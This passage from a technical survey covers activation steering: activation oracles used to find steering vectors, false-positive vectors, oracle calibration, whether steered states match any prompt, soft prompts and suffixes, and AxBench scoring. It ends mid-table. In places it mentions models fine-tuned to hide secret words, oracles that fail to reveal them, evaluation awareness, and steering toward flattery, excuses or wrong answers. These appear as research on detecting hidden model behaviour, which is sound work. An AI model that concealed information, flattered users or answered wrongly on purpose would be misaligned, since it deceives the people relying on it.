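If r = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), both of length 5, then r′ is (7, 7). Doubling v to (8, 6) gives the same r′ because the formula keeps only v's direction. An oracle therefore can't distinguish a weak version of a vector from a strong one, so a search that uses its outputs can find a direction but not a steering strength.

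The oracles' answers are useful but often wrong. In one test, researchers fine-tuned copies of a model to hint at a secret word without naming it. Given hidden states from one of these copies, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Oracles for open models also recovered about 14% of the facts that other copies had learned about fictional people.

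### Using the answer as a loss

Let q be a question, a the wanted answer, and v the vector at the placeholder. The loss is

L(v) = −log P(a | v, q)

where P is the probability the decoder gives. The decoder's weights stay fixed, and the gradient runs from the answer through the decoder's layers to v. Unlike a text classifier, the decoder needs no workaround for the sampling step, because v is itself an input, the answer a is fixed, and the search samples no text.

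Pan and colleagues use this loss to change a model's behaviour in the following steps:

1. Describe the behaviour in a prompt to the target model, such as "Please speak like a pirate."
2. Give the decoder the hidden states of this prompt and ask it 15 fixed questions, such as "How will the assistant express themselves?" Keep its answers as the targets. This way the targets resemble answers the decoder gives naturally.
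3. Run the target model on ordinary instructions that don't mention the behaviour, and pass their hidden states to the decoder with the same questions.
4. Compute the loss for the target answers, and pass the gradient back through the hidden states to a small LoRA adapter on the target model's layers up to layer 15.

The last step adjusts weights, so the result is a fine-tuned model, not a steering vector. Pan and colleagues chose to adjust weights because repeating the optimisation for every prompt would take a lot of compute. In principle, the same gradient could update the hidden states directly.

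The sentiment test used openings that usually lead the model to the opposite tone. A classifier graded the continuations from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). Steering with the method towards positive text scored 2.83, little better than a written instruction (2.80) and below a method that uses contrasting prompts (3.19). Steering towards negative text scored 2.41, the lowest and therefore best score, compared with 2.69 for the instruction and 2.52 for the contrast method. The method's texts were also the most varied in both directions.

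Pan and colleagues steered a model only towards personas that were not in the decoder's training data. In one example, they steered it to love the Golden Gate Bridge. When asked the colour of the sky, it answered blue and then brought up the bridge's orange. They take successful control as evidence that the decoder reads concepts correctly, since a decoder that made up its answers shouldn't provide a useful gradient. But a decoder that reads ordinary hidden states correctly can still misread the unusual ones that an optimiser finds.

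### Finding a steering vector from noise

*Dreaming Vectors*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, optimises a vector against the oracle released with *Activation Oracles*, then tests whether the vector steers Gemma 2 9B. The project had a 20-hour limit because it was an application to a research training programme, and AI tools wrote nearly all the code.

The search starts from random noise. To find a vector for birds, the author put the vector at the placeholder, asked "What group of animals is the model thinking about? Answer in one word", and made "Bird" the wanted answer. The loss was

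L = max(0, L_oracle − 0.01) + 5 × (‖v‖ − 1)²

where L_oracle is the negative log probability of "Bird". The first term falls to zero once that probability passes 99%, so the optimiser stops pushing. The second keeps the vector's length near 1. If the probability is 0.5 and the length is 1.2, the first term is 0.68, the second is 0.20, and the loss is 0.88. The penalty only keeps the numbers stable during training, because the oracle ignores length anyway.

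The author ran 150 steps of gradient descent, scaled the result to length 1, multiplied it by 300 and added it to Gemma's hidden states at layer 21, halfway through the model. Running more steps didn't help.

When asked to name five animals, Gemma normally listed an elephant, a giraffe, a dolphin, a tiger and a penguin. With the vector added, it listed a sparrow, a robin, a blue jay, a cardinal and a wren, even though the search used no texts about birds and never ran Gemma.

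Other concepts worked less well. A vector for "the user is a man" changed a list of wedding clothes from a dress and veil to a jacket, trousers and tie, but only when the author subtracted it. Adding it produced a mixture of dresses and a tuxedo. Another run for the same concept gave men's clothes in Dutch. The loss depended only on one answer to one question, so a vector that also switched the language did equally well on it. Searches for owls, for business topics and for birds combined with Dutch failed.

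The author estimates that most of the examples showed a signal about 40% of the time, but did not have time to count properly. The author wrote the prompts, picked the examples and judged the answers by eye. Adding random vectors of the same length would have shown how often strong steering changes an answer by chance.

The layer may also have been a poor choice. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, used the same Gemma oracle on the secret-word task and got the best accuracy with hidden states from layer 10.

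The successes may have a less favourable explanation. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Gemma, and the search inserts the vector near the oracle's input, so the optimiser could have found a vector that steers the oracle into saying "Bird". The same vector might then steer Gemma. The author thought this unlikely because layer 1 and layer 21 represent concepts differently, but did not test it. A test would need an oracle built from a different model.

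### Two vectors for birds

The author then searched for false positives, vectors that get the answer "Bird" from the oracle but don't change what Gemma writes. This required adding a term to the loss:

L_false = max(0, L_oracle − 0.01) + D + 5 × (‖v‖ − 1)²

To compute D, the author ran Gemma on neutral prompts with and without the vector at strength 300 and averaged the squared difference between the hidden states at layer 40, close to the output. The search kept the vector with the smallest D among those that still produced "Bird" with more than 99% probability.

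| | First vector | False-positive vector |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle's probability of "Bird" | over 99% | over 99% |
| Change at layer 40 on neutral prompts | 52 | 1.5 |
| Five animals, strength 300 | sparrow, robin, blue jay, cardinal, wren | dog, cat, elephant, giraffe, lion |

At strength 500 the false-positive vector still produced no birds, and at 1,000 Gemma repeated a generic phrase about domestic animals. The pattern was the same in all three runs of the experiment. The neutral prompts in the loss did not include the test question, so the search did not directly optimise for the absence of birds.

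The oracle therefore gave the same answer, with nearly the same confidence, for a vector that steers and one that doesn't. The first section described the same problem for probes, which can use a direction that later layers ignore. An oracle can go wrong in many more ways than a linear probe because it processes the vector through dozens of non-linear layers. The false-positive search worked reliably only for birds, so the experiment shows that these false positives exist but not how common they are.

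The author also compared the ordinary optimised vectors with difference-of-means vectors for the same concepts, made from contrasting texts Claude wrote. Nearly all the cosine similarities were below 0.05. Two random directions in Gemma 2 9B's 3,584-dimensional hidden space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value, so the two methods found almost unrelated directions. The oracle also recognised the concepts in the difference-of-means vectors.

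One explanation is that many different directions can bring out the same concept. Another is that a vector starting from noise needs to move only a short way to satisfy the oracle, so it keeps most of its random starting direction. To help distinguish the two, one could repeat the search from several starting points and check whether the vectors that steer have anything in common.

### Confidence, wording and blind spots

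Requiring 99% confidence from the oracle may not exclude false positives, because its confidence can be unreliable. Torrielli and colleagues measured this reliability on the secret-word task, with 6,000 samples per method for each of four oracles. When asked to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, the Gemma 2 oracle output "100" on essentially every sample, though only 21.7% of its answers were right. A larger Qwen oracle's stated confidence was higher on average for wrong answers than for right ones.

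The probabilities behind the answers were more useful. The Gemma oracle gave its correct answers a higher probability than its wrong ones in about 67% of comparisons. Sampling 20 answers and measuring their agreement raised this to 72–75%, depending on the sampling temperature. Scoring each of the 20 possible words directly did best, at 92%, and raised accuracy from 21.7% to 59.0%. In free text, generic words such as "secret" had taken probability from the right answer.

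*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) also found that answers are more accurate when samples agree. Keeping only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed raised accuracy on the secret-word task from 46.6% to 94.3%, but discarded about four fifths of the items.

All these figures come from hidden states that a model produced while processing text. They are weak evidence about optimised vectors, which are selected because the search pushed their scores above 99%. In *Dreaming Vectors*, a large share of the vectors that passed this threshold did not visibly steer, so 99% confidence didn't mean a 99% chance of steering. Agreement between sampled answers can't correct this either, since at 99% probability nearly every answer is the same.

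The wording of the question also affects an oracle's accuracy. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, and gave an oracle hidden states from the point where the model wrote its recommendation to walk. This should have been an easy test, since the answer was in the text. On the same hidden states, the oracle was right in 2 of 16 cases when asked "What answer is this model going to give?", 7 when asked "What is the model recommending?", and 11 when asked "Is the model going to say walk or drive?"

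When asked a closed question, the oracle picks one of the options even if the hidden state contains no relevant information. On prompts about philosophy, recipes and other unrelated subjects, Jo's oracle answered "drive" in 19 of 23 cases, so "drive" was much weaker evidence than "walk". These are small samples from one model and one question, but Bauer and colleagues found a similar bias on a different task, where oracles built on Qwen often answered "No" whatever the question. On a test for flattery, accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing, but ranking cases by the difference between the "Yes" and "No" scores put a positive case above a negative one 83% of the time.

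Researchers can correct for such biases by comparing the scores of the possible answers and subtracting the scores the oracle gives on neutral text. The order of the options can also affect the scores, so *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) presents the two options in both orders and averages the results. Rewording the question is a quick way to test an optimised vector. If the vector produces "Bird" with the question used in the search but not with three paraphrases, the optimiser has probably exploited the wording.

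An oracle can also fail on particular concepts. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained a separate oracle on each copy's hidden states. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time, oracles trained on a model hiding a different word named it 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a model hiding the same word named it only 35% of the time.

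The oracle still represented the hidden word, since a probe could identify it from the oracle's own hidden states. Removing the fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 of the oracle restored much of the word's probability, so training had changed how the oracle uses that information to answer. A plausible cause is that the word was present throughout training but was never the answer to a training question, so the oracle learned to ignore it. The gap was smaller for models trained to refuse every request for the word, though all the oracles did worse on those models.

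If the oracle can't report a concept, the search may find no vector for it even though a good one exists, which is the opposite error from a false positive. The search for owls could have failed for this reason, as the author suspected that the oracle had never learned what an owl is.

Better training reduces some of these errors. Bauer and colleagues argue that many questions in *LatentQA* are about facts that the hidden states don't contain, so training on them rewards guessing. They wrote new questions about what a model would do later in its reasoning, designed to be hard to answer from the earlier text alone. With this and other changes, a score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, though the oracles still made things up frequently.

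*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) describes newer systems that learn by reconstruction. One model describes a hidden state in words, another rebuilds the hidden state from the description, and training rewards an accurate rebuild. The second model can also turn words into vectors without a gradient search. *VERS* (2026) edits the description of a hidden state, turns the original and edited descriptions back into vectors, and builds a steering direction from them. A description can contain false statements and still allow a good rebuild, so the resulting vector needs the same testing as one from an oracle.

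### Testing the vector on the model

If an oracle answers "yes" for a hidden state from ordinary text but not for neutral text, that is evidence that the state contains information about the concept. It doesn't establish that the model uses this information. For an optimised vector, a "yes" shows only that the search succeeded.

The test of a steering vector has to use the text the steered model writes. Running the oracle on the model's hidden states is not enough, because those states include the added vector. At the layer where the vector is added, the oracle could get "bird" from the vector itself, whatever the model then writes. For the test, the experimenter adds the vector to the target model, asks questions that leave the concept open, such as a request for five animals, and has a grader that played no part in the search read the answers. The experimenter should also ask the same questions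 without steering, with a random vector of the same length, and with the vector subtracted, since the wedding-clothes vector worked only when subtracted. The search should be repeated several times, because one run can find a vector that works and the next can find one that doesn't.

The search could instead include the target model in its loss, as the false-positive search did, but reward changes towards birds rather than penalise every change. That would require example answers about birds or another judge of the text, and the oracle's main advantage is that it needs neither. It is simpler to propose vectors with the oracle and choose among them with the target model, much as AutoPrompt proposes tokens and then tests them.

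## Whether an optimised vector has an equivalent prompt

A steering vector that passes these tests is still useful only to someone who can alter the model's hidden states. A prompt with the same effect would work in any chat window, and if it consisted of ordinary words, it would also show a reader what the vector does. "The same effect" can mean three things: the prompt produces exactly the hidden states that steering produces, it produces states close to them, or it only makes the model behave the same way, for example by answering in German.

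### Exactly the same hidden states

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that there is almost never a prompt that produces exactly the same hidden state as steering. A model has a fixed vocabulary and a limited context length, so it can receive only finitely many prompts. Each prompt produces one hidden state at a given layer and token position, so prompts can reach only finitely many points in a continuous space, and a steered state would have to land exactly on one of them.

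An equivalent prompt is easy to rule out at the first token for almost any steering vector. Let h be the unsteered hidden state at that token and v the steering vector. The steered state h + v equals the state h′ that a different first token would produce only if v = h′ − h. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, fewer than 50,000 vectors meet this condition, and a vector drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of being one of them.

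At later tokens the vector also acts through attention to earlier, steered tokens, so a subtraction no longer settles the matter. The proof uses a property of the network instead. If the multi-layer perceptron in each layer uses a smooth function such as GELU, every hidden state is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, which means that it equals its Taylor series near every point. The argument then runs as follows:

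1. Take one prompt with steering and another without it, and let g be the squared distance between their hidden states at two chosen positions. g is an analytic function of the weights.
2. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. For example, x² − 1 is zero at only two points of the line.
3. Find one setting of the weights at which g is not zero. Random starting weights then have probability zero of making g zero.
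4. There are finitely many prompts to compare with, and a finite sum of zeros is zero. So with probability one, no prompt matches.

Training changes the weights, so they are no longer random. For trained weights, Mishra and colleagues rely on Nikolaou and colleagues (2025), who showed that different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states and that this remains true after a finite number of training steps.

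A difference-of-means vector isn't random either, because it comes from the model's own states. But it is a sum and difference of analytic functions of the weights, so the same argument applies once someone finds a suitable setting of the weights for step 3. To construct one, Mishra and colleagues assume that the texts behind the vector differ in length and that no token position holds the same token in every text of a set. Chat prompts break the second condition as written, because they all start with the same markers. The proof needs only one suitable setting, so a different construction could probably repair it for chat prompts.

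Choosing v = h′ − h forces a match at one position, but Mishra and colleagues prove that the states then almost surely differ at the next position. They do not prove this for a vector found by gradient descent. Their argument should extend to a search that takes a fixed number of plain gradient steps from a fixed start, because the result is also an analytic function of the weights, but this would need its own proof.

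The theorem rules out only exact matches. It applies even to a random vector a billion times shorter than the hidden state, which would hardly change the model's output. No prompt reproduces the resulting state exactly, but the unchanged prompt is practically equivalent. The theorem also treats hidden states as real numbers, while computers store them with limited precision. Mishra and colleagues say that it doesn't cover quantised models, which store numbers in few bits, and they leave close matches to future work. In one caption they go further and state that no real prompt exhibits the steered behaviour, but the theorem is only about hidden states.

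### Looking for a close match

Mishra and colleagues also tried to turn steered states back into prompts. They used SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that reconstructs a prompt from the hidden state at each position. SipIt tries tokens from the vocabulary at the first position until one reproduces the recorded state, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this takes at most a million trials, whereas there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts.

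The experiments used three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, two steering vectors, and ten prompts per vector. SipIt recovered the original prompts from unsteered states. From steered states it always failed at the first token, because no token produced a state close enough to match. Even at high steering strengths, when the researchers took the nearest token anyway, they usually recovered the original prompt, which produced the unsteered answer. A 4-bit quantised version of Llama gave similar results.

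The toy model from the first section shows what a close match would look like. Steering moved the state (2, 1) to (6, 4). None of the four texts has that state, but the German text at (5, 4) is 1 away from it, while the original state is 5 away. In the real models, the nearest state was usually that of the original prompt, but SipIt considers only prompts of the original length, so it could not find an equivalent prompt that adds an instruction.

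To test longer prompts, the researchers put up to 64 example questions with steered answers before the test question. They measured how far the unsteered hidden states at the test question and its answer were from the steered ones. On Llama, the distance was smallest with no examples and grew as they added more, even though the model began to behave as it did under steering with 32 or 64 examples. On the Qwen and Gemma models, the distance rose only slightly or stayed flat.

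This is good evidence that the examples didn't recreate the steered states, but they may still have worked in a related way. A long context changes hidden states in many ways, and the distance includes all of those changes. Measuring the change along the steering vector would have shown whether the examples moved the hidden states in the same direction as steering.

In a smaller trial, the researchers showed the small Llama a steered answer and told the model to copy it. The model copied the answer word for word, but its hidden states at those words still didn't match the steered ones. So two runs can produce identical text from different internal states.

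The theorem does not cover soft prompts, because they can take any value. Mishra and colleagues fitted between 1 and 15 soft vectors for each prompt, trying to reproduce its steered answer. None succeeded, and neither did the real tokens nearest to those vectors. They describe the experiment as preliminary, and its target was hard because the vectors had to reproduce a particular text instead of a general property such as its language.

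### A suffix that imitates a German vector

Akar, in a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, set an easier target and reached it. The method, ActGCG, looks for 20 ordinary tokens to append to an English prompt so that the model answers in German:

1. Compute a difference-of-means vector for German at each of four layers (10, 14, 18 and 22 in Gemma-2-2B).
2. Run the plain prompt and add these vectors, multiplied by a strength α, at the filler tokens. These are the markers that the chat format places between the user's text and the answer. Record the resulting hidden states as the target.
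3. Append 20 tokens, all "x" at first, and change them with greedy coordinate search for 250 steps to reduce

L(s) = Σ_ℓ Σ_p ‖a_{ℓ,p}(s) − t_{ℓ,p}‖²

Here s is the suffix, ℓ runs over the four layers and p over the filler tokens, a is the hidden state with the suffix in place, and t is the target. The filler tokens are convenient for the comparison because they are the same for every prompt and come directly before the answer.

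Adding the vectors at the filler tokens of Gemma-2-2B, with α = 2, succeeded on 90% of the 30 test prompts, as the first section reported. A separate suffix for each prompt, with no vector added, succeeded on 86.7%, one prompt fewer. On two Qwen models and a Llama model, the suffixes worked for 29 or 30 of the 30 prompts. Akar compared this with the usual form of greedy coordinate search, which makes a fixed opening more probable, in this case "Hier ist meine Antwort auf Deutsch:" ("Here is my answer in German:"). That succeeded on only 36.7% of prompts on Gemma and 83.3% on the smaller Qwen model. Matching only the direction of the hidden states, not their length, succeeded on at most 53.3% of prompts on Gemma.

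The suffixes don't contradict the theorem, since they only bring the hidden states closer to the target. Akar's target is also easier to match than the steering in the inversion test, because Mishra and colleagues added the vector at every token, while Akar added it only at the few tokens before the answer. The rest of the answer followed from those tokens.

The second section gave Akar's results for replacing the 20 tokens with 20 soft vectors. The table compares the vectors with the tokens by how many of 30 prompts got a German answer.

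| | Gemma-2-2B, α = 1 | Gemma-2-2B, α = 2 | Qwen3-1.7B, α = 1 | Qwen3-1.7B, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix of tokens | 16 | 26 | 24 | 29 |
| Soft suffix | 29 | 28 | 28 | 21 |

At strength 1, the soft suffix does much better than the token suffix on Gemma and somewhat better on Qwen. At strength 2, the token suffix nearly catches up on Gemma and does better on Qwen, where the soft suffix often produced empty answers. This is probably because token suffixes fall short of the target, so setting the target too far away compensates, while a soft suffix reaches even a target that is too far away. With 30 prompts and usually one random seed, the smaller differences could be noise. Running Gemma at higher numerical precision alone raised the token suffix's result from 16 to 21 at strength 1.

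Akar also converted suffixes back into vectors. For each prompt, the thesis subtracts the hidden states at the filler tokens without the suffix from those with it, and adds the difference as a steering vector, without the suffix. At strength 2 these vectors gave German answers to 63.3% of the prompts. The average of all 30 vectors did better, at 80%, perhaps because averaging cancels what is specific to one prompt. Both scored below the suffixes themselves. A suffix stays in the context, where every word of the answer can attend to it, while the recovered vector acts only at the filler tokens. (*Steer Like the LLM* also goes from prompt to vector, fitting steering to the changes that an instruction causes.)

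German is a favourable test case, since a three-word instruction already expresses it. Starting the search from "Please answer in German" instead of a row of x's made no difference on Gemma or Llama and slightly lowered the scores on the Qwen models. Akar cautions that success depends heavily on the concept, and that a suffix can match the target states closely without producing the behaviour.

### Prompts and vectors as shifts in belief

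Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a theory of why a prompt and a vector might produce the same behaviour. They treat the model as if it held a degree of belief that a concept applies, such as "I am someone interested in science". Bayes' rule, with the odds in logarithms, gives

log odds after the prompt = log odds before it + log of the evidence in the prompt

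Examples in the prompt add evidence. Earlier work had found that each further example counts for less, so the evidence from N examples grows as γN^(1−κ), where γ and κ are constants and κ lies between 0 and 1. A steering vector changes the log odds before the prompt. If a linear classifier can read the concept from a hidden state, adding αv raises the classifier's log odds by a fixed amount per unit of α, whatever the text. Together this gives

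log odds = b + aα + γN^(1−κ)

where b is the model's starting inclination and a is the effect of one unit of steering strength. Applying σ turns the log odds into a probability.

Suppose b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1 and κ = 0.5. Without steering, the log odds reach zero when √N = 6, so it takes 36 examples to make the concept as likely as not. At strength 1 this takes 16 examples, and at strength 2 it takes 4. The first unit of steering therefore replaces 20 examples and the second replaces 12.

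Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using five sets of yes-or-no questions about personality and beliefs, each asking whether the model would say a given statement. They varied the steering strength and put up to 128 answered questions in the prompt, then fitted the four constants to the average probability of the answer that matched the concept. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98. The predicted and observed numbers of examples at which the model switched sides correlated at 0.97. Steering and prompt examples also combined in this way when the model had to learn a rearranged set of sentiment labels.

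The fit is impressive for a formula with four constants, but it mostly supports the claim that examples and steering add up in log odds. An ordinary logistic regression on α and N^(1−κ) has the same form and involves no beliefs. The formula holds only for moderate steering strengths, beyond which steering stopped having a steady effect. On one small model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The formula treats each concept as either present or absent, so it doesn't yet cover the choice among, say, 32 languages.

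Mishra and colleagues call Bigelow and colleagues' theory a useful abstraction but reject the idea that prompts and steering are the same mechanism. Steering can put a model in states that no prompt produces, so there may be no set of examples that leads the model through the same internal steps. This is compatible with the theory, which predicts the probability of an answer, because many different hidden states can give the same probability. Under the theory, a vector and a prompt are equivalent for a given question if they add the same amount to the log odds.

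Soft prompts give further evidence that similar results can come from different computations. In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared a written instruction, worked examples and a soft prompt on the same tasks, which involved classifying sentences written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet by sentiment, topic or intent. At each layer, the researchers measured how easily a linear classifier could separate the hidden states of sentences from different categories.

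Worked examples made the categories easier to separate in the sentence's hidden states from the early and middle layers onwards. An instruction changed those states little and acted mainly on the last token, where the answer begins. Soft prompts were more accurate than the examples, but they left the earlier layers almost unchanged and acted in the later ones. They also made categories for unrelated tasks harder to separate, so a soft prompt trained for sentiment makes topics harder to separate. The study covers only classification, mostly on synthetic sentences, so it can't show whether a soft prompt for German differs from a German instruction in the same way.

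### Nearest words can mislead

If a vector behaves like some prompt, it might be possible to recover the words of that prompt from the vector. The simplest way to try is to replace each soft vector with its nearest token. Akar did this to the soft suffixes for German, and the resulting text produced no German answers.

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that the nearest words can be anything one likes. They trained soft prompts on GPT-2 Large with the loss

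L(z) + λ × (average squared distance between z and the embeddings of a chosen text)

where L is the usual loss on the task, z is the soft prompt and λ is 0.01. The chosen texts were 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences. On SST-2, the film-review task, accuracy averaged 91.9%, compared with 92.4% for soft prompts without the added term. The nearest tokens reproduced the chosen text with an overlap of 98.1%. Across five tasks, the overlap was usually at least 94% and the relative loss of accuracy under 2%.

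One prompt for sorting news by topic was 89.2% accurate, though it read as an instruction to draw a conclusion from two given facts. Another, for rating film reviews, read as a line of code. Soft prompts whose nearest words correctly described the task did no better than those whose nearest words were irrelevant. Both kinds were about 1.5% less accurate than unrestricted soft prompts.

Khashabi and colleagues explain this with geometry. Every token has a region of the embedding space in which it is the nearest token. Each region contains infinitely many points, and the layers above can respond very differently to two points in the same region. In the toy example of the relaxation gap, the best vector had a loss of 0 but was in the region of token A, which had a loss of 0.9. Larger models had more of this freedom, and matching a text lowered accuracy by 0.2% in the largest GPT-2 and 1.2% in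 the smallest. Very short prompts had less freedom, so four-token texts were hard to match without losing accuracy.

The experiment deliberately pushed the vectors towards misleading text, so it shows that soft prompts can have misleading neighbours, but not that all of them do. A plausible reading of a vector therefore doesn't prove what the vector does.

### Descriptions in place of nearest words

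A sum of concepts might describe a vector better than its nearest words. Chen, Li and He (2024), in *Concept Based Continuous Prompts for Interpretable Text Classification*, replace the matrix P of soft prompt vectors with a product

P ≈ CQ

where each column of C stands for a concept and Q contains the weights. GPT-4o writes candidate descriptions, such as what a positive review looks like. An algorithm chooses a varied and representative subset, a text encoder turns the descriptions into the first version of C, and gradient descent then adjusts both C and Q. With all the training data and a single prompt vector, the result scored 90.7% on SST-2 with BERT-Large, against 91.0% for the original soft prompt. On GPT-2 Medium it scored 91.7% against 90.5%. With two vectors on GPT-2 Medium, it dropped to 84.0% against 90.6%.

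Chen and colleagues prove that suitable C and Q always exist, but this is little evidence that the concepts explain the prompt. If there are at least as many concepts as prompt vectors, one can copy the columns of P into C and let Q select them, which matches P exactly without involving any concept. Gradient descent also adjusts C after the text encoder has filled it, so a column may end up far from the description it started with. High accuracy shows that the product of C and Q works as a prompt, but not whether the descriptions explain it.

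Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, have the model itself describe the soft prompt. Their method, InSPEcT, runs the soft prompt through the model and records the prompt's hidden states at one layer. It then gives the model a list of descriptions of other tasks, such as "Identify the emotion expressed in this text: joy, sadness, anger, fear", followed by placeholders. It replaces the placeholders' hidden states with the recorded ones, and the model continues the list. For a soft prompt trained on SST-2, Llama 2 wrote "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative".

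Unlike the decoders in the previous section, InSPEcT needs no training. It worked better for longer soft prompts and for more accurate ones, and its best descriptions named every category in the task. It also revealed shortcuts in some soft prompts trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their descriptions contained words that happen to correlate with a particular label in the training data. Models using these prompts tended to over-predict that label when the word appeared, while those using prompts whose descriptions lacked such words did not, on average.

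Ramati and colleagues point out that their descriptions aren't replacements for the soft prompts, since a model that reads a description doesn't necessarily produce the same labels. Many descriptions were also unclear, particularly early in training, and the tests covered only classification.

### Testing the model's own description

Hewitt and colleagues tested descriptions as prompts, a method they call plug-in evaluation. They asked Gemma what each of their learned words meant, replaced the word in the prompt with Gemma's answer, and measured the steering again. They tried both a list of single-word synonyms and a longer description, which Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote after reading Gemma's answers to twelve questions, with and without the learned word. The table shows what share of the gap between the usual answers and the training answers each version closed.

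| Concept | Learned word | Longer description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short text | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Using the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering the user | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Declining with an excuse | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Giving a wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The longer descriptions are the best evidence that an optimised vector can have an equivalent prompt in ordinary words. They matched the learned word on four or five of the seven concepts, although nobody had trained the model to describe it. But a description can score well without being accurate. The one for wrong answers specified "a random string of characters" and incomplete sentences, which count as wrong but don't resemble the training answers. Gemini may also have inferred some concepts from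 the style of Gemma's replies. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this for "like", because replies under the learned word used "like" more often.

The synonyms seem to reflect the starting point of training as much as its result. Hewitt and colleagues started the word for wrong answers from the embedding of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "small", "tiny", "little" and "mini". The word for using "like" also started from "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The word for short text started from "accurate", and its synonyms were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". This would be expected if training moves an embedding a short distance that greatly affects later layers but barely changes which words are similar to it.

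In an early experiment with a word for single-sentence answers, Gemma generated "lack" as a synonym. Adding "Give me a lack answer" to questions cut the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median length of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. "Lack" is a readable token, but a person reading the prompt would not guess its effect.

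### Rewriting a suffix so that it transfers

Akar also tried to make the suffixes readable, and this had a large effect on transfer to other models. Akar first trained one universal suffix for 20 prompts at once, instead of one per prompt. Halfway through the search, a language model rewrote the suffix as fluent text of the same length, and the search continued from the rewritten suffix. The table shows the share of German answers for suffixes trained on Gemma-2-2B.

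| | Training prompts | New prompts | On Gemma-1.1-2B | On Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewrite | 90.0% | 73.3% | 65.0% | 5.0% |
| Rewrite by GPT-5.5 | 95.0% | 96.7% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Rewrite by Llama-3.1-8B | 85.0% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 100% |

The transfer results in the first row come from the 20 training prompts, and those in the other rows come from the 30 new ones. Akar considers the training prompts easier, so the change of prompts probably doesn't explain the jump from 5% to 100% on Gemma-2-9B. Unreadable suffixes do sometimes transfer. One trained on Llama-3.2-3B worked on 95% of prompts for the 1B version, and one trained on Qwen3-1.7B worked on 95% for an older Qwen model of similar size but only 60% for Qwen3-4B.

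The timing of the rewrite also mattered. When the language model rewrote the suffix only at the end, the success rate was 70% with GPT-5.5 and zero with Llama-3.1-8B. Rewriting can remove whatever made the suffix work, and the search has time to repair it if the rewrite happens halfway through.

The rewritten suffixes matched the target hidden states on Gemma-2-2B no better than the unreadable ones, so a closer match doesn't explain their better transfer. Akar suggests that the rewrite gave the search a new starting point. A simpler possibility is that the rewrite put a request for German into words that other models can also follow. A rewriting model would find this harder to do for a concept that is harder to name than a language.

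## How steering is scored and what it costs

### The AxBench score

Many of the scores in the previous sections come from AxBench. Its 500 concepts come from Neuronpedia, a public website with labels for features inside language models, and many concern single words more than broad ideas. After a method has trained on 144 texts for a concept, Wu, Arora and colleagues draw 10 everyday requests from AlpacaEval, a collection of instructions for evaluating assistants, and have the model answer each one at 14 steering strengths. They use five of the requests to choose the best strength for that concept and the other five to score the method.

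GPT-4o-mini gives every answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (C), for fluency (F) and for relevance to the request (R). The score is the harmonic mean of the three grades,

3 / (1/C + 1/F + 1/R)

or 0 if any grade is 0. A fluent text about the concept that ignores the request gets the grades (2, 2, 0) and scores 0. An answer with the grades (2, 1, 1) scores 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2. An ordinary average would give both answers 1.33.

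AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's three grades before averaging over answers. If one answer gets (2, 2, 0) and another gets (0, 2, 2), the method scores 0 because each answer has a grade of 0. Averaging the grades first would give (1, 2, 1), which has a harmonic mean of 1.2. An average score of 1 can mean that every answer got (1, 1, 1), or that half the answers scored 2 and half scored 0.

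In the original comparison, written prompts scored highest at 0.894. LoReFT came second at 0.741, while LoRA scored 0.615 and features from sparse autoencoders scored 0.165. Later methods such as PSR and FLAS have outperformed written prompts.

That last result may reflect the labels as much as the features. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) matched features to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and tried 20 strengths for each match. The features scored almost as well as LoRA, though still below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen attribute part of this to tuning the strength for each feature, and they write that AxBench used one strength for all of them. But the AxBench paper (Wu, Arora and colleagues) describes choosing the strength separately for every concept, so the better labels are more likely the cause. The new pipeline also keeps only features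 that look easy to steer with, which raises the average.

### Why one strength says little

When Wu, Arora and colleagues raised the steering strength, relevance fell steadily for every method. The concept grade kept rising in later layers but rose and then fell in earlier ones. The grades below are invented but follow this pattern.

| Strength | Concept | Fluency | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
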